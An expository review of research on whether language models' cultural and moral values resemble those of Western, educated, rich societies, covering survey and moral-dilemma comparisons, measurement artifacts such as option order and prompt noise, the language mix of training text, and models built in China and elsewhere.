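If a model's default answers suit Finland, a user in Jordan might tell it to answer like a Jordanian. Tao and colleagues tested this approach by asking each model to respond as an average person born and living in each country. This cut GPT-4o's average distance from a country's real position by about a third, from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan's position from 4.10 to 0.36. The remaining average of 1.57 is roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay's. GPT-3.5-turbo improved less, from 3.35 to 2.83.

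Naming the country brought a model's answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81% of countries, depending on the model. For the rest, the distance stayed the same or grew. GPT-4o's default answers matched Finland's well, but naming Finland raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. Its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48. A model's default position on the map is therefore a poor guide to what it can say about a country when asked.

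Durmus and colleagues found a similar problem with Russia. They asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Its default answer was noncommittal, with a probability of 0.8% for "morally unacceptable". When it answered for a Russian, that probability rose to 73.9%, which reflected a stereotype. In the survey, about 31% of Russians called such sex morally unacceptable, almost the same share as among Americans, and 42% called it acceptable.

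In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of prompt, separating approaches that earlier studies had mixed together. They asked four recent models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 countries. The first prompt only translated the question. The second also named the user's country, the third told the model to answer as a person from that country, and the fourth asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The team then measured how far each prompt moved the model from its English default toward the real survey answers. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the defaults started about 0.31 to 0.37 from those answers.

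| Model | Translation only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

A positive number means the answers moved closer to the country's. Prediction worked best for three of the four models, and it worked better for religion and gender roles than for democracy or trust in institutions. The second column is closest to ordinary use, where a chatbot may have a user's location but no instruction to imitate people who live there. In that column, the change was small or slightly negative. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did no better than the American models.

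The number of responses works out to one per question, country and prompt, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared that single answer with the full spread of opinion in a country. Even a typical answer would leave a gap wherever people disagree, so the changes in the table are more informative than the starting gaps.

### Moral dilemmas and moral foundations

The largest body of human data on moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, with choices such as young or old people, larger or smaller groups, and humans or pets. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and the countries fell into three broad clusters: Western, Eastern and Southern. Visitors chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of their countries.

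In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), Kazuhiro Takemoto put these dilemmas to four models and compared their answers with the global human average. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended this to 52 models. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters came fairly close to human choices, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones. Many models also applied particular principles more rigidly than people do. Comparing models with the global average cannot show which societies they resemble.

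Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared countries. They translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages, put them to 19 models, and described each model's choices by six percentages, such as how often it spared humans over pets or women over men. The distance between these and the human percentages could range from 0 to 2.45. A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 25 percentage points on each preference, and only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below that. GPT-4o Mini was furthest from the human percentages, largely because it nearly always made the same choice where people were divided.

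These results do not show the WEIRD pattern. For most models, the distance from human choices was not significantly related to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to human choices in Chinese (a distance of 0.38) and Hindi (0.51) than in English (0.58). The team also found no strong relation between a country's level of development and how well the models matched it, whereas Atari and colleagues had found a correlation of .85 for survey answers. One possible reason is that these dilemmas leave out religion, sexuality and the family, on which rich and poor countries differ most. The design also differs, since the models answered in each country's languages, through machine translation, and with an opening phrase that pushed them to choose because many would otherwise refuse. When the team suppressed refusals in four open models, the models' choices moved closer to people's.

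Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used the Moral Machine's translations into ten languages and generated 6,500 dilemmas. They had to drop five of their twelve models, including all Llama 2 versions, which refused every prompt. The remaining models' choices varied with the language, but no model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

Llama 3 70B was the furthest from human choices in the study by Vida and colleagues. It tended to spare the smaller group, and pets over people. In the study by Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the same model was among the three closest. The prompts may explain the difference, because Jin's team asked whom the car should save, while Vida's team asked the model to pick one of two scenarios by number. A model that thought it was picking the group to save would seem to prefer the outcomes that most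 people reject. Vida's team also points to the prompt to explain why GPT-3.5 favored smaller groups in the team's test and larger ones in Takemoto's.

Moral foundations questionnaires cover broader concerns. The theory behind them, as *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) summarizes it, describes a person's or a culture's morality by the weight given to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Critics found the first questionnaire biased toward WEIRD populations, which is why psychologists developed a second version, according to *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024).

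*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested several models on such a questionnaire in six languages. Care scored fairly high in most languages, while scores for the other four concerns varied. Sanctity stood out in Hindi, and all five concerns scored fairly high in Chinese. These differences could reflect something the models had learned about the cultures, or only the different associations of a few translated words. The paper treats the scores as a supplementary check, not as evidence of what the models "really" value.

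*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reflect how much moral opinion differs between countries. It used answers from 55 countries to 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable. The models made countries look far more alike than they are. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' estimates. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and some dated from 2019, so the result may not apply to current systems.

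### Advice to users

People often ask chatbots for personal advice but rarely ask them to fill in surveys. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave aging parents for a job abroad. The dilemmas were written as if by users in ten countries. For each country other than the United States, the models received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with the sentence "I am from [country]", and in English with that sentence. The study collected 840 responses.

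Two other language models scored each response from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). From these scores, Jeripity Venkata subtracted the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. For example, he compared advice about arranged marriage with the country's attitude to divorce. A positive difference means the advice was more individualist than the average survey answer.

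The average gap was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had similar gaps, and Gemini's was smaller (+0.46). Among countries, the gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85), followed by India (+0.82), while Germany's was +0.68. The topic mattered as much as the country. The gap reached +1.85 for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career and +1.78 for the arranged marriage. It was −0.26 for an employee who thinks a manager is wrong, because all three models tended to advise caution.

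Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society, but the way the gap is calculated suggests a simpler explanation. Of the ten countries, Japan had the most individualist survey score, ahead even of the United States, and Nigeria had the least. If a model gave everyone identical advice, subtracting these scores would still put Nigeria at the top and Japan at the bottom. The models' advice did vary with the country named, but the negative gap alone does not show that they stereotyped Japan. The survey score is based on questions about divorce, religion, gender, obedience and authority, so a secular country such as Japan can look individualist without being Western.

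Ten dilemmas are a small sample, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, and the two judging models agreed only moderately, with a correlation of .575. The size of the average gap also depends on whether a 4 from a judge means the same as a 4 on the converted survey scale. If the judges had scored all the advice three-quarters of a point lower, the average gap would have disappeared, but the differences between topics and countries would have remained.

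## How far the survey comparisons can be trusted

Language models may not meet two assumptions that survey researchers make about people: that they hold a view before being asked, and that small changes to the questionnaire will not alter it much. Chat models usually pick their words at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The answer can also change with the wording of the question, the order of the options or the tone of the instructions, and sometimes the model refuses to answer. If these effects shift a model's answers by as much as two countries differ, a resemblance between GPT-4o's answers and those of Finns means little.

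### Order and format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of option order with questions that have little to do with values. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Like Durmus and colleagues, they recorded the probability each model gave to each option. All the models favored whichever option was labeled A. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change the population GPT-2 seemed to represent from mostly male to mostly female.

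The team removed this bias by averaging each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the American answers, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

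A model that splits 50/50 on every yes-or-no question will look similar to a country where 55% say yes and distant from one where 90% do, although it favors neither answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, on the World Values Survey and Pew questions Durmus and colleagues had used, models seemed closest to the populations whose answers were most evenly spread. Some rankings of countries may therefore reflect how divided each country is. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because some models strongly favor one answer, as Anthropic's did on the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy.

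Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, listed the options in ascending or descending order, and requested either the number of an option or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the order or the response format often had an effect larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

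Khan and colleagues also showed that a question's format can produce a striking result. Other researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and had concluded that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and again found that the model favored some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. That doesn't prove that the model has no leaning, since a neutral option also lets a respondent avoid stating a slight preference, but a "deeply ingrained" bias should still appear when that option is available.

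Short questionnaires may also cover too few dimensions to compare cultures reliably, whether the respondents are people or models. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, and then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. With very few dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones about as well as random groups would. A model that resembles Swedes on the ten questions of the cultural map may not resemble them on other subjects.

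The same team was more pessimistic than Tao and colleagues about asking a model to answer for a named country. With a plain instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another. Worked examples chosen by an optimization program reduced the ratio to 1.94. On this measure, Brazilian opinion would be a better guide to Japanese opinion than a model imitating the Japanese. Part of the gap may be because a model gives single answers, which tend to be more extreme than a national average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) instead reports that the models' answers for different countries were too similar and were near the middle of almost every scale.

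### Recognizing the question

Many psychological questionnaires contain reversed items, so that a person who agrees with everything does not get a high score. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models separately on ordinary and reversed items and often got two different profiles for the same model. It attributes most of the models' apparent consistency to response bias, such as a tendency to agree. That tendency may explain GPT-3.5's high scores for both independence and interdependence.

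Wording can also reveal what a question is meant to measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrote 84 items about personality and values to make their purpose less obvious. In all eight models, the personality items then grouped less clearly by trait. The trait an item targeted explained 24% of the variation in answers, down from 49%. For the values items, the corresponding share fell less, from 53% to 43%, and that drop could be chance.

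The researchers also compared four models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning strengthened the link between the value a question targeted and the model's answer, but only when the wording made that value easy to recognize. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but a questionnaire used to measure how tuning changes a model's values may partly measure how well the model recognizes the questions.

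### Noise on the cultural map

An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Ahmad applied these concerns to the cultural map in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They put its ten questions to 12 models and placed them among 88 countries. Each model answered every question under 30 prompts, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person") in each of three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one included phrases such as "We'd love to hear what you think", and the combative one demanded a direct answer. To measure random variation, the researchers also ran one prompt ten times. For each model and question, they calculated

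noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across prompts) / spread between models,

where each spread is a standard deviation, and the last one is that of the models' average answers to the question. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B rated its happiness from 1 to 4, the spread was 0.48 across runs and 0.26 across prompts. The models' averages had a spread of 0.59, so the ratio is about 1.25. Above 1, a single answer cannot reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group.

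The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations, or 42%. The other three of the 120 combinations had no ratio because of refusals. The table gives each model's position in the standard tone. Positive numbers indicate self-expression values in the second column and secular values in the third.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular | Questions with ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
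| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

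All ten models that have a position fall on the self-expression side. Their positions vary more on the traditional-secular axis, where even the three Qwen models, from one developer, range from slightly traditional to extremely secular. The models therefore show a consistent skew toward self-expression, but not toward all the values that distinguish Sweden from Jordan.

Individual models' positions are much less secure. Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, about as far as GPT-4o lay from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. A low ratio does not guarantee stability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, yet 25 of the other 29 prompts produced a different answer from the first prompt. Its ratios are also too low, because the researchers could not vary its random seed and so recorded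 no variation between runs.

Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model tuned for Arabic, did the same for the question about national pride. The refusals were also unstable, since AceGPT answered the national pride question in five of the ten repeated runs. Refusals are especially damaging because they remove the questions on which countries differ most. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can cause other problems. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the median ratio for that question was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's wording.

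### Instrument or training data

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude from these results that the Western skew reflects how researchers have given the survey to models more than it reflects training data. Their ratio cannot support this conclusion because it divides noise by the spread between models. Suppose that every model rated the justifiability of abortion between 8 and 9, while national averages ran from 2 to 9. The models would share an obvious skew, but they would differ so little from one another that a small amount of noise would push the ratio above 1. A test of the skew should instead divide noise by the spread between countries.

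The threshold is also strict, because adding the two kinds of noise assumes the worst case. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Qwen2.5-7B's happiness ratio from 1.25 to 0.93. The ratio also describes a single answer, whereas the positions in the table average ten prompts, which should cancel some of the noise. Averaging within one tone does not remove the effect of the tone, but the friendly and combative tones both moved models further toward self-expression and secular values on average, so the neutral tone did not create the skew.

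Nguyen and Ahmad also argue that if training data were responsible, models built for non-Western users should move toward those users. AceGPT is a weak test because a missing answer leaves it without a position on the map. When the researchers substituted the middle of the scale for that answer, AceGPT landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, but they offer this only as an illustration. The Qwen models are a better test, because they learned from a great deal of Chinese text and still fall on the self-expression side. However, they also learned enough English to answer the questions, and the study used only English prompts.

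The order of the survey's answer options could cause the skew. Five of the ten questions mainly determine a country's place between survival and self-expression. On three of them (happiness, trust and signing petitions), the first option is also the self-expressive one, and Nguyen and Ahmad never changed the order. A model with the preference for "A" that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found would score closer to Sweden regardless of what those questions were about. This may inflate the scores, but it does not explain why GPT-4o answered the homosexuality question with 10, the last number on the 10-point scale, under every prompt.

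### Scenarios in place of survey questions

Some newer tests don't use survey questions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the map. Each offers two defensible courses of action, such as one that respects authority and one that favors personal autonomy. The score is the share of secular or autonomy-minded choices. The scenarios cover seven areas of life and put the model in four roles. Twenty models answered in English, and 11 of them also answered in Russian.

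The scores depended heavily on the role the model was given. The average share was 0.57 when the model acted on a user's behalf and 0.80 when it judged someone else's behavior. Switching to Russian changed the scores by only about 0.03 on average. The ranking of the models was more stable than the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, though some models in the middle of the list moved by 9 to 14 places. A finding that one model is much more secular than another is therefore more reliable than any single model's score.

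GYROval cannot show whether the models are WEIRD, because no people have answered its scenarios. Its results may also partly reflect the order of the options. The secular or autonomy-minded choice came second in 129 of the 141 items whose direction an automatic check could identify, and the researchers did not swap the options in the main test. It is also unclear how well any fixed-choice test predicts what a model writes freely. Didenko and colleagues cite another benchmark, STONIC, in which a model's ranking of values on a questionnaire barely correlated (0.04) with the ranking in its free-text responses to situations.

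*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on customs instead of values. Each of its 304 questions about food, family or leisure has four answers, each typical of a different place, and none is wrong. The researchers rotated the answers through all four positions, so a preference for one letter could not produce the result. After correction for how often each of the 12 cultures appeared, British answers made up 18% of six models' choices and American answers 17%. If the models had no preference, each culture's share would be 8%. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers made up 3% each.

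The gap remained when the prompt named the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice, so it can't be due only to models reasonably guessing from the English questions that the user was British or American. With the location named, the models picked the right culture's answer 50 to 66% of the time, and less often for Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam than for better-represented places. China and South Korea ranked ahead of Spain and Greece, so the ranking doesn't simply favor Western countries.

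### Which people within a country

All these comparisons treat a country as one respondent, although most of the variation in values lies within countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with individuals instead. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions on subjects such as trust, climate change and gay rights. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each answered every question 20 times in English, and the team kept the most common answer. For each question,

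agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of options).

On a question with five options, identical answers score 1 and answers one step apart score 0.8. A person's overall score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered.

The models agreed more with people who had more education, with a noticeable jump from master's to doctoral graduates. They also agreed more with people who had higher incomes, felt financially comfortable or had grown up without money troubles. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest. The gap was larger for religion, with Protestants scoring 0.051 higher than Muslims and Orthodox Christians. There was no consistent pattern by age, as some models agreed more with the young and others with the old.

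The largest gap between countries was 0.090, between Sweden, which had the highest agreement, and Bulgaria, which had the lowest. Agreement was generally highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries. These differences are real but small, since the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step on a five-option question.

Within Europe, the models resemble the Western, educated and rich parts of WEIRD. The survey has too little contrast to show much about "industrialized" or "democratic", although people on farms and in the countryside agreed with the models slightly more than city dwellers did. The acronym leaves out religion, the largest social division. Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views may account for the religious division, since several questions concern gender equality and gay rights.

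The differences between countries hardly shrank when the team reweighted every country to the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, so Sweden's lead probably isn't mainly due to having more graduates or fewer poor people. Country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual agreement, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or success. A study that asks about current political issues will therefore tend to find larger national differences than one that asks about personal values.

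The social gaps need more caution, because the team did not adjust them for country. Some of the difference between comfortable and struggling households may reflect differences between countries, such as Sweden and Bulgaria. The overall scores can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, 0.745, but it often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues found that such response habits did not explain their main results, though these habits may have affected some of the patterns for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

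People who spent the most time online agreed with the models more than average, but so did those who spent the least. This complicates the obvious explanation for the survey findings, which is that models resemble the people who write most of the internet.

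## What the training text contributes

The idea that models resemble the people who write most of the internet assumes that WEIRD societies produced a disproportionate share of the training text, and that the leanings a base model picks up from that text survive later training. The skew in the text is fairly easy to document, but it is harder to establish whether the leanings survive, because models trained on different text usually differ in many other ways too.

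### Who writes the web

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month but leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. People who write mostly in closed groups therefore contribute little to it, wherever they live.

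English's share of the web depends on whether one counts sites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, but this measure counts a small English blog the same as an enormous Chinese portal. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from a group that studies languages on the internet, counts pages and puts English at about 20%, barely ahead of Chinese. By contrast, Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 of Common Crawl's longer documents and found 43% in English and 4% in Chinese.

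Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training text, so Takase and Honda also estimated it. They had each base model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and identified the language of each passage, assuming that a model's unprompted output contains languages in roughly the same proportions as its training text.

| Text | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole web (OBDILCI) | 20.1% | 19.0% | 2.2% |
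| Million most visited sites (OBDILCI) | 21.8% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, US) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 3 (Google, US) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, China) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japan) | 73.7% | 2.0% | 21.3% |

The method is approximate. For Llama 2, whose language mix Meta did publish, the estimated ranking of languages correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the published one, which supports the order more than the exact percentages. Still, the differences are large. Even the Chinese and Japanese models seem to have learned from a much higher proportion of English than Common Crawl contains.

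Web addresses give a rough idea of where the pages come from. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, European domains such as .de supply 29.7% of pages, Asian ones 8.9% (up from 2.5% in 2016) and African ones 0.6%. Another 45% of pages are on .com or .net domains and could come from anywhere.

Language is an even poorer guide to place. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of which countries language datasets represent, warns about this for English in particular. Spelling narrows down the origin of English text a little. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched six bodies of training text for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in -ize or -ise. American forms made up 73 to 87% of the spelling matches and 61 to 75% of the vocabulary matches. British conventions are standard in the schools and newspapers of India, Nigeria and Australia,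 so the English that models learn from is probably more American than the world's English speakers are. But American spelling doesn't prove that a writer is American, since a writer in Lagos may have a spell-checker set to American English.

Nayeem and Rafiei also found that American forms dominated all 21 public datasets for later training that they checked, including preference data, where American forms made up about 80%. Models write many of the responses in preference data, so some of this skew may come from the text those models were originally trained on.

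### What counts as good text

Developers filter web text before training on it, to remove duplicates, advertisements and pornography, and a filter can favor some authors over others. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, and used it to select Common Crawl pages that resembled the first group. Those sources are themselves skewed. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that an Anglo-American perspective dominates English Wikipedia, and that 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

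Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was small. The average score was one point higher where local home values were double, or where the share of college graduates was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the characteristics of schools and their areas explained 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject matter made a much bigger difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same scores.

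The writers were all at American schools, so the study can show a preference for the "educated" and "rich" parts of WEIRD within one Western country, but not how the filter treated text from elsewhere. The filter is also old, and newer ones often rely on a language model's ratings of text quality. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes FineWeb-Edu, a large English collection whose filter was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3 70B of how educational web pages were. The developers of two Arabic models then reused the prompt for those ratings, which had been written for English pages, according to *Fanar* (2025) and *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). In Tahakom's case, the educational filter for Arabic pages kept 137 billion words, against 171 billion for the alternative, and produced the model with the best test scores.

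A model learns more about a culture when it is trained on more text in that culture's language. Takase and Honda found that scores on tests of Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used for training on Japanese text, regardless of the total amount of training. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.7, and a version with further training on Japanese scored 58.3. But a model can correctly answer questions about Japanese New Year customs without its answers reflecting any Japanese person's values.

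### Do a base model's leanings survive preference training?

The two reward models that gave their highest scores to "Love" and "Freedom" come from a larger study of this question. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open-weight reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 wordings of a prompt asking for the best or worst thing in the world and recorded how each model scored one-word answers. The words came from a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted vocabulary by agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friends).

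When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of agency, such as success, higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words of communion, such as love and friendship, higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect was of medium size, and both groups still put communion ahead of agency. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five words of communion and none of agency, and the Llama-based models had 3.7 of communion and 2.3 of agency.

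Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. They found the same difference in both the chat versions and the base models, so it existed before any rater had compared two answers.

They also ran the mathematics of preference optimization backwards. If rewards can turn one model into another, then the difference between any two models implies a set of rewards that would turn the first into the second. For a word to which Gemma gives probability g and Llama gives probability l, they calculated

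score = ½ × (g + l) × ln(l / g).

The logarithm is the implied reward, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Multiplying it by the average probability stops words that neither model is likely to produce from dominating the list. For the chat versions of the same two models, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,500 words and word fragments, with a score of 0.50, and "Love" ranked second to last, with −0.39, above only a piece of formatting. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

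The ten reward models in these comparisons may have differed because their developers used different preference data. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own, starting from the small Llama and Gemma chat models and using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Subsets of a second dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, gave similar results for similar amounts of data. The team estimates that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

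Even after more than 630,000 comparisons, two reward models from another team, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, still differed strikingly. The team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved the model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues also tried Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B as a starting point. It leaned toward communion even more than Gemma did. Its distance from Llama didn't shrink at all during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and a gap remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from the second dataset.

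This is good evidence that preference data do not erase all of a model's earlier leanings, but much weaker evidence about WEIRD values. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies and learned mostly from English, yet they lean in different directions, so "American text" is too coarse a description to predict what a model will favor. Agency and communion also do not measure how WEIRD a model is, and the results for moral vocabulary do not clearly mark the more individualist model as the more WEIRD one. In answers about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words of loyalty and sanctity higher. A WEIRD divide would more likely put all three on the same side. The study also did not vary the training text on its own. The two families differ in design and in how their developers selected and ordered the text, and any of these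 differences could matter.

### Models built outside the United States

Chinese and Arabic models offer a natural experiment because their developers trained them on more text from non-WEIRD societies. If training text shapes a model's values, these models should give different answers from other models.

Chinese models tend to answer surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. They measured how closely the pattern of each model's answers matched those of individual Chinese and American respondents, after correcting for any tendency to rate everything high or low. On the values questions, the models' match with Americans was on average about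 0.30 higher than their match with Chinese respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. The values comparison excludes five models that refused some questions every time. On the moral questionnaire, the models also matched Americans more closely, and a model's origin made no detectable difference.

The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, although the Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values.

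The moral questionnaire separates the two populations poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, but every model's answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin. The models' margin shrank by about a third when the team left out the questions about care, which Americans endorsed strongly and Chinese respondents only moderately. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers commonly train chat models to be harmless, which could raise their scores for care. That would be an effect of tuning, not of the original text.

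The same paper describes an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that found the opposite. Two American models gave individualist answers, and two Chinese models gave collectivist ones. That study's only human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a different survey, Geert Hofstede's, which measures six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They added up a model's distance from a country on all six and counted a total of 90 or less as a strong match. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 68.5 and 76.25 from the United States when asked in English. Both models stayed closer to the United States than to China in every condition, including when the question was in Chinese and the model was told to answer as a Chinese person. The only strong match with China came from an American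 model, GPT-4.1, when asked in Chinese.

Hofstede's formulas include constants that researchers choose for themselves, and Luther and Brown chose theirs to center the models' scores on the scale. The measured distance between a model and a country therefore depends partly on that choice. Changes between conditions are safer to interpret, and they show that the American model adapted more than the Chinese ones.

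A similar comparison raises doubts about calling the skew WEIRD. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models, including DeepSeek's and one from the French company Mistral, with six countries on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Summed over all the models, the distance was smallest for the United States (1,028), but Iran came next (1,129), ahead of India (1,276) and France (1,310). Japan and China were furthest away, at almost 1,680 each. Perhaps Hofstede's dimensions don't measure what separates Iran from France on the World Values Survey.

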